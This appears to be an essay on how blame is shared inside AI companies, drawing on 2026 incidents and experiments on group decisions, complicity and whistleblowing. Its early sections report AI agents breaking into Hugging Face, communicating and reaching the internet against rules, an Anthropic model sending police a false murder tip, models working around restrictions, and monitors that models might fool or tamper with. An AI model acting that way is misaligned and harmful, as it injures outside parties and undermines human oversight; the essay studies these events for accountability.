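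The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, after testing had resumed. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or why it mattered. But responders had found the board in the same shared service on 27 June, eight days before that incident. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that engineers did not understand the wider significance of what they had seen in May until an audit in July.

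If a company knows only what its leaders know, OpenAI learned of the problem on 19 or 20 July. If it knows everything its staff know, OpenAI knew by the end of May that agents were communicating and reaching the internet against its rules, and by the end of June that a cybersecurity test was involved. Even by that broader standard, OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, because no employee did. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI might be a victim too, although OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack. Counting everything staff knew therefore supports blaming OpenAI for ignoring a danger, but not for knowingly allowing a break-in.

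OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its summary that they "should have". The summary's wording comes much closer to admitting fault, and it fits the facts better. On 5 July the company found that something had taken control of an important service, and two days later it resumed the same kind of test without understanding what the agents had been using the service for.

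OpenAI also found that its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on those tests. This evidence is limited because it concerns the August version of the system, which OpenAI had improved with hindsight from the incident. Still, OpenAI already had monitors in May and ran them on many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on tests in which it deliberately switched off other safeguards.

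The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of forty experts set up by the UN General Assembly, devoted its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026), to the incident. The panel stressed that no human had directed the individual steps, and that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical puzzle about models. The criticism is a little unfair, since the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, names overlooked cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson. But Tucker and colleagues are right about blame, because the lack of human direction during the break-in does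 not explain why the tests continued after three groups of employees saw signs of trouble.

The team in May could have insisted on an explanation, the on-call staff in June could have stopped the test, and whoever approved the restart in July could have asked for the service's history first. It would be harsh to blame the on-call staff much, because they had to judge an unfamiliar event quickly and had no clear rule for it. OpenAI has since written a rule that responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within thirty minutes that the alert is false. The company is also specifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, so these powers were evidently not clear enough before.

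OpenAI has answered as a company, but no individual has publicly answered for the decisions in the table. The company published its findings, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena. TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that fifteen states had earlier told the company to preserve documents. It also pointed out a gap in European law, which requires companies to report serious incidents only for models on the market. The main model in this incident was never on the market.

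The period of the May and June warnings matters most for blame, and it is also the one outsiders know least about. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, after those warnings. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI for information about them, and the company has not always volunteered such information. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed an earlier incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki, only after Reuters had revealed it. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

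### Anthropic and the false police tip

Anthropic's case is different because apparently no employee knew about it for more than two months. On 18 July 2026, one of the company's models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model wrote on the form, "I may have information regarding this case" (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered it more than two months after it was sent (Mitchell, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026) and informed the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). Most of the delay was therefore in noticing the tip, since Anthropic reported it within about nineteen days of finding it.

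Two days after informing the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The report describes other actions Anthropic's models had taken on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, a model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

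Anthropic had already been looking for problems of this kind. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that, after OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left a test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Even the collective knowledge doctrine is hard to apply to such a misunderstanding, because it adds up what the employees of one company know, and here the relevant facts may have been split between two companies. Anthropic announced the results on 30 July, twelve days after the false tip, but the search evidently did not uncover the tip.

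Neither what the leaders knew nor what all the staff knew together would include the tip. Anthropic could find it only because some record existed. The philosopher Alexander Bird has argued that a community can know something in this way. He imagines a scientist who publishes a discovery that everyone forgets, until a researcher finds the paper in an index years later. In Bird's view, the scientific community knew the result all along, because it was stored where anyone who needed it could find it. Jennifer Lackey objects that this separates knowledge from action, since a group cannot act on something that none of its members is aware of. Her objection is stronger for a company's test records than for a library, because researchers look things up when they need them, but nobody at Anthropic had a reason to search for a message to the Philadelphia police.

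It is more sensible to say that Anthropic did not know but should have. A company that lets a model use the live internet during a test can foresee that the model may contact real people, and it can check the outgoing messages within days. The people who could have acted were those who granted the access and those who decided how soon to review the results. Anthropic answered to the police and the public, again without naming anyone. Fortune reported in October that the police called the delay "unacceptable". The harm was small, but the same delay could have been very serious if the recipient had believed the message.

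### Evidence that no employee has examined

One person would need about twelve working years to read 141,000 test records at ten minutes each. AI companies increasingly give such work to AI systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes automated monitors that the company runs over records of its tests, and a system that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models already included material from an automated auditor that tested a model and an automated judge that wrote up the results.

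AI systems also do a growing share of the research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the company's knowledge of AI's role in its research comes partly from AI. In an October securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the code contributed in September.

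Suppose that an AI monitor reads every record of a new model's tests and reports that it found nothing dangerous. The chief executive reads only that report and approves the release. If a company knows only what people in it know, it knows that the monitor's report was favourable but not what the records contain. It can still know that the model passed if somebody has good evidence that the monitor is reliable. Similarly, a hospital can know a patient's blood sugar from a machine's reading because technicians test the machine against samples whose sugar content they already know.

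An AI monitor is harder to trust than a blood test because it may share weaknesses with the model it is checking. Two checkers that each miss one dangerous record in ten will together miss only one in a hundred if their errors are independent, but the second adds nothing if similar training leads both to miss the same records. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the old legal rule that one witness is no witness, and count one model checking another as a single witness. A model might also tamper with the evidence. In an April 2026 report on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered whether a model with extensive access inside an organisation could manipulate the organisation's decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

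Reading a random sample by hand is not enough to test a monitor for rare events. If four of the 141,000 records contained a serious incident, someone who read a thousand at random would have only about a 3% chance of finding one. A better test would be to plant records of known incidents among the rest and count how many the monitor catches. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, require something similar of public bodies: people whose work relies on AI must be able to verify that it is functioning correctly. There is no obvious reason to expect less of a company. Schmitz and Bryson also argue that when responsibility disappears into an AI system, the cause is a negligent choice about how to design the system or the institution.

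Reliability may still not be enough for blame. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox argues that a group of humans and AI systems deserves blame for an action only if it could apply its understanding of right and wrong to that action. He thinks today's AI systems have no such understanding, so the humans must supply it by playing an appropriate role. A company whose staff merely pass on an AI system's verdicts might then escape blame for a particular release. That would perversely reward the company for removing its staff from the decision. But it could still be to blame for removing them, because people made that earlier decision and could foresee the result.

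The company's ignorance would be hardest to excuse if the monitor found a danger and sent an alert that nobody opened. The company would be in a worse position than OpenAI was in May 2026, because the monitor would already have connected the facts and employees would only have needed to read the alert.

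## How people act and are judged when a decision is shared

Two vetoes protect the public only if their holders will use them, and each holder may be less careful because the other also has a veto. Psychologists use "diffusion of responsibility" to mean that people feel less responsible when others share a decision, while logicians use the term differently. Experimenters have studied whether people behave worse when they share a decision, and whom others blame afterwards.

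### When nobody can prevent the harm alone

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered people money to let mice die. The details here come from an earlier version of the paper (Falk and Szech, 2017). Of 252 people, mostly students, 124 decided alone whether to take €10 and have a healthy mouse gassed, or get nothing and save it. The other 128 chose simultaneously in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Anyone who chose the money received it, but all eight mice died if even one member chose it. Of those deciding alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups.

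No group member could guarantee that the mice lived, so the experiment tests how people behave in a responsibility gap. A similar gap can arise when several officers must all agree to withdraw a dangerous model.

Falk and Szech explain the difference with a calculation. A person takes the money if it is worth more to her than the moral harm of the deaths multiplied by the chance that her choice decides whether the mice die. Suppose the €10 is worth 10 to her, and she puts the moral harm of killing one mouse at 15 and of killing eight at 40. Alone, she saves the mouse. In a group, if she thinks there is a 20% chance that the other seven people will all refuse, the expected harm of taking the money is 20% of 40, or 8, so she takes it.

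People's beliefs about their groups fit this account. Of the 17 who expected nobody else to take the money, only one took it. But about 18% of those who saw no chance that their choice would matter still refused it, so not everyone reasoned this way.

Every mouse in every group died, mostly because the rule spared the mice only if all eight members refused the money. Even if the members had behaved exactly like the people who decided alone, all eight would have refused in fewer than 1% of groups.

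A second experiment, with 481 people, used donations to a charity for children with cancer instead of mice. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% kept €10 for themselves when they could have given the charity €15. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled everyone's donation, 58.3% kept the money when they chose simultaneously and 72.1% when they chose in turn. But most of those who chose in turn did so after someone had already cancelled the donation. Among the 87 who chose while it could still be saved, only 32.2% kept the money.

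When the participants repeated the choice, selfish choices rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups that decided simultaneously and 14.2 in groups that decided in sequence, but hardly changed among people deciding alone. The groups had just learned that someone had destroyed the donation, so holding back seemed pointless. Competing AI companies are in a comparable position if each earns money from its own release and any one release is enough to cause the harm. People do act on the belief that "somebody else would have done it anyway", though Thompson may be right that it is a bad excuse.

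### When one refusal is enough

In an experiment published in 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested an arrangement more like a pair of vetoes. In one version, a person chose alone between a fair and a selfish division of money. In another, two people chose, and the selfish division took effect only if both chose it. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) explains that people who simply prefer the fair division should choose it in both versions. If they switch to the selfish division when the decision is shared, they may have been fair when alone only to avoid condemnation, and sharing the decision gave them cover.

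About a quarter of those deciding alone chose the selfish division, compared with about two-thirds of those who shared the decision. At those rates, both members of a pair would choose it about 42% of the time, so adding a second person who could veto the selfish division made it more likely. Each version had only about twenty deciders, so the figures are rough, but this result is more worrying for release procedures than the one about the mice. The extra chance to take the money without deciding the outcome cannot explain it, because here either the selfish gain and the harm both occurred or neither did.

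Adding a second person with a veto reduces harm only if it does not make the first approver too careless. If one officer deciding alone would approve half of all dangerous models, two officers judging independently would let as many through only if each approved about 71% of them. A second approver therefore helps even if they are somewhat less careful than a lone approver would be, but not if they approve whatever a colleague has approved.

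People can also be less willing to challenge misconduct in a larger group. In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (2018), participants played thirty rounds of a game in which people could steal, and penalties became possible in the last fifteen. Stealing then fell more in groups of two than in groups of five. Among groups of five, it was lower when members had unequal positions than when they were all alike. The experiment could not separate the effects of diffusion of responsibility from those of the greater rewards of stealing in a larger group, but the results fit the idea that people act more readily when one of them is the obvious person to do so.

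### Whom people blame after a series of votes

Sharing a decision may also let people escape blame. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher let participants choose a fair or an unfair division of money, or leave the choice to someone else, and then let others punish them. People who delegated the choice shifted the blame, and the chance to do this was a strong motive for delegating. If the public reacts as the participants did, OpenAI's chief executive could avoid much of the blame for an unpopular launch by having someone else make the decision.

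*Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting* (Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy, 2014) reports the closest experiment to a series of approvals. It put 144 participants in groups of six, and three members of each group voted publicly, one after another, on how to divide 30 points. The fair division gave everyone five points, while the unfair one gave each voter nine and each non-voter one. A non-voter could then spend one point to take up to seven points in total from the voters. The non-voters stated how they would punish each voter after every possible sequence of votes. The table shows the average number of points they deducted when the unfair division won.

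| Votes in order | First voter | Second voter | Third voter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair, unfair, unfair | 1.50 | 1.85 | 0.86 | 4.21 |
| Unfair, unfair, fair | 1.86 | 1.92 | 0.26 | 4.04 |
| Unfair, fair, unfair | 1.68 | 0.07 | 2.39 | 4.14 |
| Fair, unfair, unfair | 0.11 | 1.83 | 2.33 | 4.27 |

Bartling and colleagues define the pivotal voter as whoever completed the majority, which is the second voter in the top two rows and the third voter in the others. Pivotal voters lost 2.12 points on average, while others who voted for the unfair division when the result was still open lost 1.72. But the pivotal voter lost significantly more than the other person in the majority only when the pivotal vote was also the last one, so the extra blame may come partly from voting last.

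After three unfair votes, nobody is counterfactually responsible for the result, but after an unfair, a fair and an unfair vote, the third voter is. Yet the non-voters deducted almost the same total number of points in both cases. The seven-point limit may have made the totals more alike, but the non-voters still deducted points when no single voter could have guaranteed a fair result. Their judgments are closer to Braham and van Hees's account, which does not require that kind of control.

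Some voters tried to avoid casting the decisive vote. Of the 43 who consistently chose the unfair division when they cast the last, deciding vote, nine voted for the fair one when they voted second after an unfair first vote. This left the third voter to decide the outcome and take the blame. Second voters in that position earned more on average by voting fair (7.75 points) than by voting unfair (7.10 points). A safety reviewer who privately wants a launch could do something similar by recording an objection that she expects the chief executive to override.

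Later experiments cast doubt on how much being pivotal matters. *Blame and praise* (Bhatia, Fischbacher and colleagues, 2024) used groups of five voters and five recipients, with about thirty recipients in each of three versions. When recipients could only punish, they took 1.52 points from the pivotal voter, compared with 1.18 and 0.99 from the two earlier voters in the majority. When they could also reward, the difference disappeared. How each person had voted explained the punishments much better than who had been pivotal. Some recipients singled out the pivotal voter, some judged everyone by their votes, and others barely punished at all.

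*Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation* (Kraus, June 2026) reported a new test with 270 participants. Kraus kept the three successive voters but marked one division as the default, and in some sessions gave the voting roles to people with better school grades. The pivotal voter no longer stood out, and being the first to choose the unfair division had more influence on punishment. This suggests that the earlier result depends on details that could easily differ between companies, though it is not a simple failure to repeat that result, because Kraus changed the design.

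*Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers* (Duch and colleagues, 2015) found that people mainly punished the member who could propose how to divide the money. According to Kraus's summary, people did not reliably punish members who had a veto. That would be a problem for a company that relies on vetoes, because an officer who doesn't veto a launch might expect colleagues to blame whoever proposed it.

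We can be fairly confident that people blame those who voted for a harmful result, and blame them less if their vote could no longer change it. We can be less sure how people would assign blame when a decision needs everyone's approval, because these experiments mostly studied majority decisions. If a safety group and a chief executive must both approve a release, either can block it, so people cannot single out one of them as having the deciding vote.

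### Groups, companies and machines

People may also punish the members of a group less just because they acted together. Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*, gave 1,002 Americans short stories about someone who harmed another person, either alone or with two others. In one, a climber notices that a harness is faulty and straps a friend into it anyway, and the friend falls to her death. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how much punishment the climber deserved. They were more lenient towards a member of a group than towards someone who acted alone, for both intentional and accidental killings. When an attempted killing failed, acting in a group made no difference.

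Keshmirian and colleagues infer that people see each member of a group as less of a cause of the harm, but do not see the member's intention as any less bad. If so, a company could reduce the discount by judging careless approvals before anyone gets hurt. The discount was modest in a second experiment with 752 people, at about six points on a hundred-point scale for the harmful acts participants judged first. The stories also did not make clear whether all three people were needed to cause the harm, and earlier research suggests that people hold contributors more responsible when each was necessary, as each is when a decision requires two approvers. Keshmirian and colleagues report that *Punishing the individual or the group for norm violation* (El Zein, Seikus and colleagues, 2020) found no discount when the people punishing were themselves the victims of unfair treatment.

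Most people seem willing to blame a company. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 Americans about "Jarvis", who uses a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. In different versions of the story, Jarvis was an employee, a company or an intelligent robot, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Participants blamed the company about as much as the employee, and whether Jarvis knew had the largest effect on blame. The result doesn't show that collectivists are right, since many people can share a mistake. It also doesn't show whether blaming a company reduces the blame for its staff, because the story about the company mentions no staff.

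When the pollution made people ill, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the employee or the company, and less than they blamed it when the pollution did no harm. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. If that is right, an AI company would gain little public sympathy by blaming a disaster on the AI system that checked the model. But the experiment used a single story, and about forty people read each version. Stuart and Kneer also note that other researchers have found that people blame robots more than humans for some decisions.

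### Expecting to justify a decision

Making people explain their decisions helps only under certain conditions. In a 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully and self-critically if they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to justify it. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and wants an accurate answer, and if people don't know the audience's own opinion. People who know that opinion tend to move towards it, and those who have already committed to a position tend to look for arguments to defend it.

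The companies' procedures fall well short of this standard. The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group probably know the launch plans of the chief executive they advise. Anthropic's two officers usually decide before outside reviewers comment on the Risk Report, so the comments may lead them to defend their decision more than to rethink it. The outside evaluators embedded at Anthropic could do more good if the officers know from the start that these evaluators will examine their reasoning.

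Lerner and Tetlock also distinguish answering for the process from answering for the result. A reviewer who answers for the process must show that she looked for contrary evidence and considered other explanations. One who answers for the result is credited if the launch goes well and blamed if it does not. Lerner and Tetlock favour answering for the process, because people who answer only for results can become defensive and cling to a failing plan. Results are an especially poor way to judge safety decisions. If a careless approval leads to disaster one time in a hundred, judging by results would reward 99 careless reviewers out of 100. However, people who answer for the process can learn to produce the right paperwork without thinking any harder.

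### From students to safety reviewers

None of these experiments took place inside an AI company. The participants were mostly students or people recruited online, and they usually dealt with strangers for small sums. They also knew what their choices would do. A safety reviewer usually has to judge whether an ambiguous test result is a sign of danger, and rarely has to choose between €10 and a certain death. The experiments show how sharing a decision affects people's willingness to cause a known harm, but they provide much less evidence about how it affects the effort people put into finding an unknown one.

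Professional reviewers also have duties, reputations and colleagues they will meet again, which could make them more careful than the participants. But when the decision was repeated in the charity experiment, people behaved more selfishly once they had seen restraint fail. Reviewers may likewise stop objecting after the company has overruled them a few times. Those who have seen an objection stop a launch could instead become more willing to object.

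A written record of who approved a launch removes the anonymity that participants in the mouse experiment had, but it may also encourage reviewers to avoid being the person whose approval is decisive. In Bartling and colleagues' experiment, where everyone could see the votes, some voters responded by leaving the decisive vote to someone else. Reviewers would find it harder to evade a record of what each of them knew and what they did about it.

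A company could test its own reviewers with little effort by giving them old safety reports with planted faults, telling half the reviewers that a second reviewer would check their work, and comparing how many faults each group missed.

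## What individual staff remain responsible for

Blaming a company does not clear the people who work there. Pettit defends blaming companies, but he also holds that individuals can be responsible for what their group does, in any of three roles. Designers set up the procedure the group uses to make decisions. Members belong to the group and help keep it going. Enactors carry out a particular act in its name. Pettit also recognises "negative enactors", who could have blocked or challenged the act but did not.

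Suppose that in the invented hospital case, the executive is the company's chief executive, a founder wrote the review procedure, trustees elect the board, and one engineer works only on an unrelated photo-search product.

| Person | Role | What they may have to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | Designer | A procedure that gave nobody the job of attacking the filter |
| Evaluator who tested the model | Member, and perhaps negative enactor | Keeping quiet if she later learned that the filter was untested |
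| Safety-group member | Enactor of the recommendation | Recommending release without asking whether the filter worked |
| Chief executive | Enactor, and a designer if she can change the procedure | Treating the condition about the filter as met |
| Trustee | Negative enactor, if told in time | Keeping directors who never question a launch |
| Photo-search engineer | Member | Very little before the launch |

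The clearest negative enactors are the members of the silent board committee. If the summary they received left out the untested filter, their main fault was not asking. Trustees are usually further from the decision. Anthropic's trustees hear about most releases after the two officers have approved them, so they are more responsible for their choice of directors than for any single launch.

Taken literally, the category of negative enactors would include much of the company, since almost anyone can message the chief executive. It seems fair to count only people who had good reason to suspect a problem and whose position would normally get them heard. An evaluator who read the final recommendation and noticed that nobody had attacked the filter meets both conditions. She could not have guaranteed that the model stayed off the market, so she is not counterfactually responsible for the release,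 but she still should have spoken up.

The founder might reply that the procedure was sensible when he wrote it, because the models of that time could not break into anything. Much of the blame then moves to whoever could have updated it. In *Who Does Wrong When an Organisation Does Wrong?*, Collins uses the term "steering members" for people who design or direct a group's procedure and can change it. She notes that a group may have none left, for instance if its constitution is decades old. AI companies can rarely use this excuse. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 between February and July 2026, so people there could change it.

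### Taking part without making a difference

Many of the people who help with a release make no difference to whether it happens. In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally do their part in it, whether or not their part affects the result. His best-known example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. More than a thousand aircraft took part, and the city was already burning when many of the crews arrived, so few of them changed how many people died. If each airman were accountable only for the difference he made, hardly anyone would be accountable for the raid.

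On Kutz's view, the engineer who prepares the servers for the launch is complicit, even if a colleague would otherwise have done the work. Porter and colleagues' test also counts her work as a cause of the release, so the case for holding her responsible doesn't depend on Kutz. But Kutz would also count a second engineer as complicit, who prepares backup servers that the company never uses, because she meant to contribute to the release even though she didn't. Other philosophers, including John Gardner, think an accomplice must make some causal contribution. The second engineer does seem to have something to regret, though the patients' families have less to complain about in her case than in the first engineer's.

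Kutz's principle is harder to apply to the photo-search engineer because it depends on how we describe the project she shares in. She has no part in the project if it is the release, but if it is the company's whole business, she is complicit in everything the company does. The narrower description is better for most purposes, since the wider one hides the difference between her and the people who worked on the release. But it becomes less convincing the more a company has a single purpose. If photo search exists mainly to fund training the next model, its engineers know that their work supports that training.

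Collins starts from three excuses for ordinary members: somebody else would have done the work, the organisation's decision explains the wrong better than any current member's decision does, and each person's contribution to the harm is tiny. She accepts that sometimes no current member did wrong and that often only the leaders did. But she argues that when an organisation does wrong, every member has a new duty to disavow it.

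Collins's argument depends on the claim that when people act within their roles and because of them, the organisation acts too, at least in one respect. The same holds when they fail to act. So if the photo-search engineer uses her position to condemn the release, the company has in one respect condemned it. If she does nothing, the company has in one respect failed to condemn it, and she is to blame for that failure. Collins thinks a citizen whose state has an unjust policy can fulfil the equivalent duty through protests, petitions or public condemnation.

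The duty to disavow gives even the photo-search engineer something to do once she knows about the deaths, without implying that she caused them. However, a thousand employees could each post a disapproving message while the model stayed on sale. Disavowal is therefore probably the least that members owe, and people with more power owe more. The duty also begins only once the company has done wrong, so it gives little guidance to a reviewer still deciding what to do before a launch.

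### "Someone else would do it"

Thompson objects that this excuse would clear everyone who was ready to do the same thing. That is a good answer to someone excusing a past act, but a researcher deciding whether to stay in her job has reason to consider what her replacement would do.

The best argument for staying is that a careful evaluator may do the job better than her replacement would. Suppose she catches eight dangerous faults in ten and her replacement would catch six. Out of twenty such faults in the company's models, four more would reach the public if she left to avoid complicity, and other people would bear the harm.

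The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. A laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare offers a job to George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. George hates such research, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue it with much more zeal. Williams thought it was not obvious that George should accept, even though a simple count of consequences clearly favors it. Such a count treats George only as a means of producing outcomes and ignores the fact that he would be the one doing the research. A person may have good reason not to devote his working life to something he thinks is wrong, even if someone else will.

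Williams explains why refusing can be reasonable, but he doesn't show that staying is wrong. A better reply is that the argument for staying because a replacement would be less careful applies only to people who do the job differently. If pressure from colleagues brings the careful evaluator down to catching six faults in ten, her presence no longer protects anyone. Someone who justifies her job this way therefore has to be more careful than a replacement even when it annoys her managers.

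The argument is also much stronger for some jobs than for others. An evaluator who leaves may make the models less safe. A researcher who makes models more capable, and who is better at it than his replacement, slows the company down a little by leaving. The fear of a less responsible replacement gives him a weaker reason to stay, unless he uses his position to influence how the company behaves. (Safety work can speed things up too, since a company can sell a model more easily if respected people have tested it.)

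Staff are also much harder to replace together than one by one. OpenAI's employees used this leverage in 2023 to restore Sam Altman, but a large group of staff could also use it to stop a release. "Someone else would do it" can be true of each employee even if the company couldn't replace them all. An employee who relies on this argument has some reason to find out how many colleagues are privately relying on it too.

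The AI-risk writer Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that he is unsure whether it is moral for a company to build a dangerous technology because it can do so more safely than its competitors. But he argues that anyone who builds it for that reason takes on an even greater responsibility to "change the circumstances". This seems as true of an employee as of a company, though an employee has far less influence.

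### What a dissenting reviewer owes

Suppose one of the seven members of the safety group realises that nobody has tried to break the filter. Her first duty is to put this in writing before the chief executive decides. This takes little effort and might be enough, because the chief executive may not know. If the chief executive goes ahead anyway, she can no longer plead ignorance. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company can log an objection after the decision, and that such a record shows the company heard the dissent but not that the dissent could have changed anything.

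If the others still want to recommend release, she should refuse to join them. If the launch requires the group's unanimous support, her refusal would block it. If the group is purely advisory, the chief executive could ignore her but could not truthfully claim that the group was unanimous.

Reporting the company to outsiders is a more serious step, because an employee may break promises of confidentiality and could be wrong about the danger. In the 1980s, the business ethicist Richard De George proposed influential conditions for when employees may go outside: the likely harm is serious, they have told their superior, and they have tried the other channels within the company. In his view, they *must* go outside if they also have documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think speaking out will prevent the harm.

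Michael Davis objected in 1996 that this treats whistleblowers as passers-by who happen to be able to help. He argued that the duty comes mainly from complicity, so employees must reveal what they know when they justifiably believe that their organisation is doing serious wrong and that their own work will contribute to it unless they speak.

The two accounts differ if the photo-search engineer finds the reviewer's memo by accident. De George would give her the same duty as the reviewer if they had the same evidence and the same chance of success. For Davis, the reviewer has a duty that the engineer lacks, because the company is using the reviewer's work to justify the launch. Davis is right that the reviewer's duty is stricter. But when patients are likely to die, it is hard to accept that the engineer may put the memo back and say nothing, so complicity can't be the only source of the duty.

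In the hospital case, the reviewer would meet De George's first condition but might not meet the last, because she knows only that nobody has tested the filter, not that it will fail. That is enough to demand a test, but perhaps not to require a public accusation. If someone had already broken the filter and the company planned to launch anyway, she would have a much stronger duty to report it.

Resigning is rarely her first obligation. If she leaves quietly, the filter is still untested and the group has lost the one person who was worried about it. She also loses access to the evidence and, on Collins's account, the role through which she could disavow the company's conduct. The case for resigning is stronger when her job is to help with something she thinks is wrong, or when the company has overruled her so often that her presence mainly reassures other people. If she does leave, she remains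 responsible for the work she has already done.

### Coxon left and Hubinger stayed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide by themselves whether to build such systems. He left the industry altogether.

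Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported that Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake. Anthropic's staff, he wrote, understood the risks but believed that no rival would act as responsibly as they would. Coxon asked researchers whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions.

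Coxon did not leave Anthropic over a particular wrong. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He had seen a limited amount in his four months there. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still had equity in OpenAI. The lost money makes self-interest an unlikely explanation for his resignation, but it doesn't show that his forecast is right.

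Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for making AI much smarter than people act as people intend. He did not explain why he was staying. Stanciuc suggests that Hubinger accepted the reasoning about less careful rivals that Coxon had rejected.

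The two men's choices may owe as much to their jobs as to their reasoning. Coxon was helping to make models more capable, so his work added directly to the danger he described. Hubinger works on reducing that danger, and his replacement might worry about it less. Each could have been right about his own position. Still, safety work isn't automatically innocent, because Hubinger's presence also makes Anthropic more credible and helps it recruit.

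Hubinger had also dissented inside the company. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he posted as evhub (2025), is a version of a warning he first wrote for Anthropic's staff. He thought that current models were pretty well aligned but was very worried about future ones. He thanked Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, among others, for comments and discussion. An employee who argues openly with senior colleagues, and then in public, has a much better claim to be useful inside the company than one who only hopes to be useful there.

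Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, also supported Coxon's account and wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. But he made clear he was posting in a personal capacity. On Collins's view, the drawback of such a disclaimer is that if Marks was not acting in his role, Anthropic did not make the statement through him, even in one respect.

Joe Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, left Anthropic to join METR, which evaluates AI systems from outside the companies, because he thought a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), written two weeks after he left, describes former colleagues who feel they must either stop and let less conscientious people replace them or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. A third option, moving to an evaluator,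 lets a safety researcher keep using her skills without building the systems, though she gives up some of her access and any say in the company's decisions.

Joe Carlsmith moved in the opposite direction. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he describes leaving a charitable funder to help design the character of Anthropic's models. He tentatively judged the company to be good for the world on balance, but gave more weight to the difference he could make personally. He also recognised that money and surroundings could distort his judgment. That risk is serious. Anthropic has since gone public, and Nolan reported before the listing that its valuation could approach $2 trillion, so employees who stay have a large financial reason to find the case for staying convincing.

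A person who resigns in protest cannot count on an audience. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's posts with similar ones. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because the public had since turned against data centres. The size of the audience is therefore weak evidence of who was right, and nobody deciding whether to resign could have predicted it.

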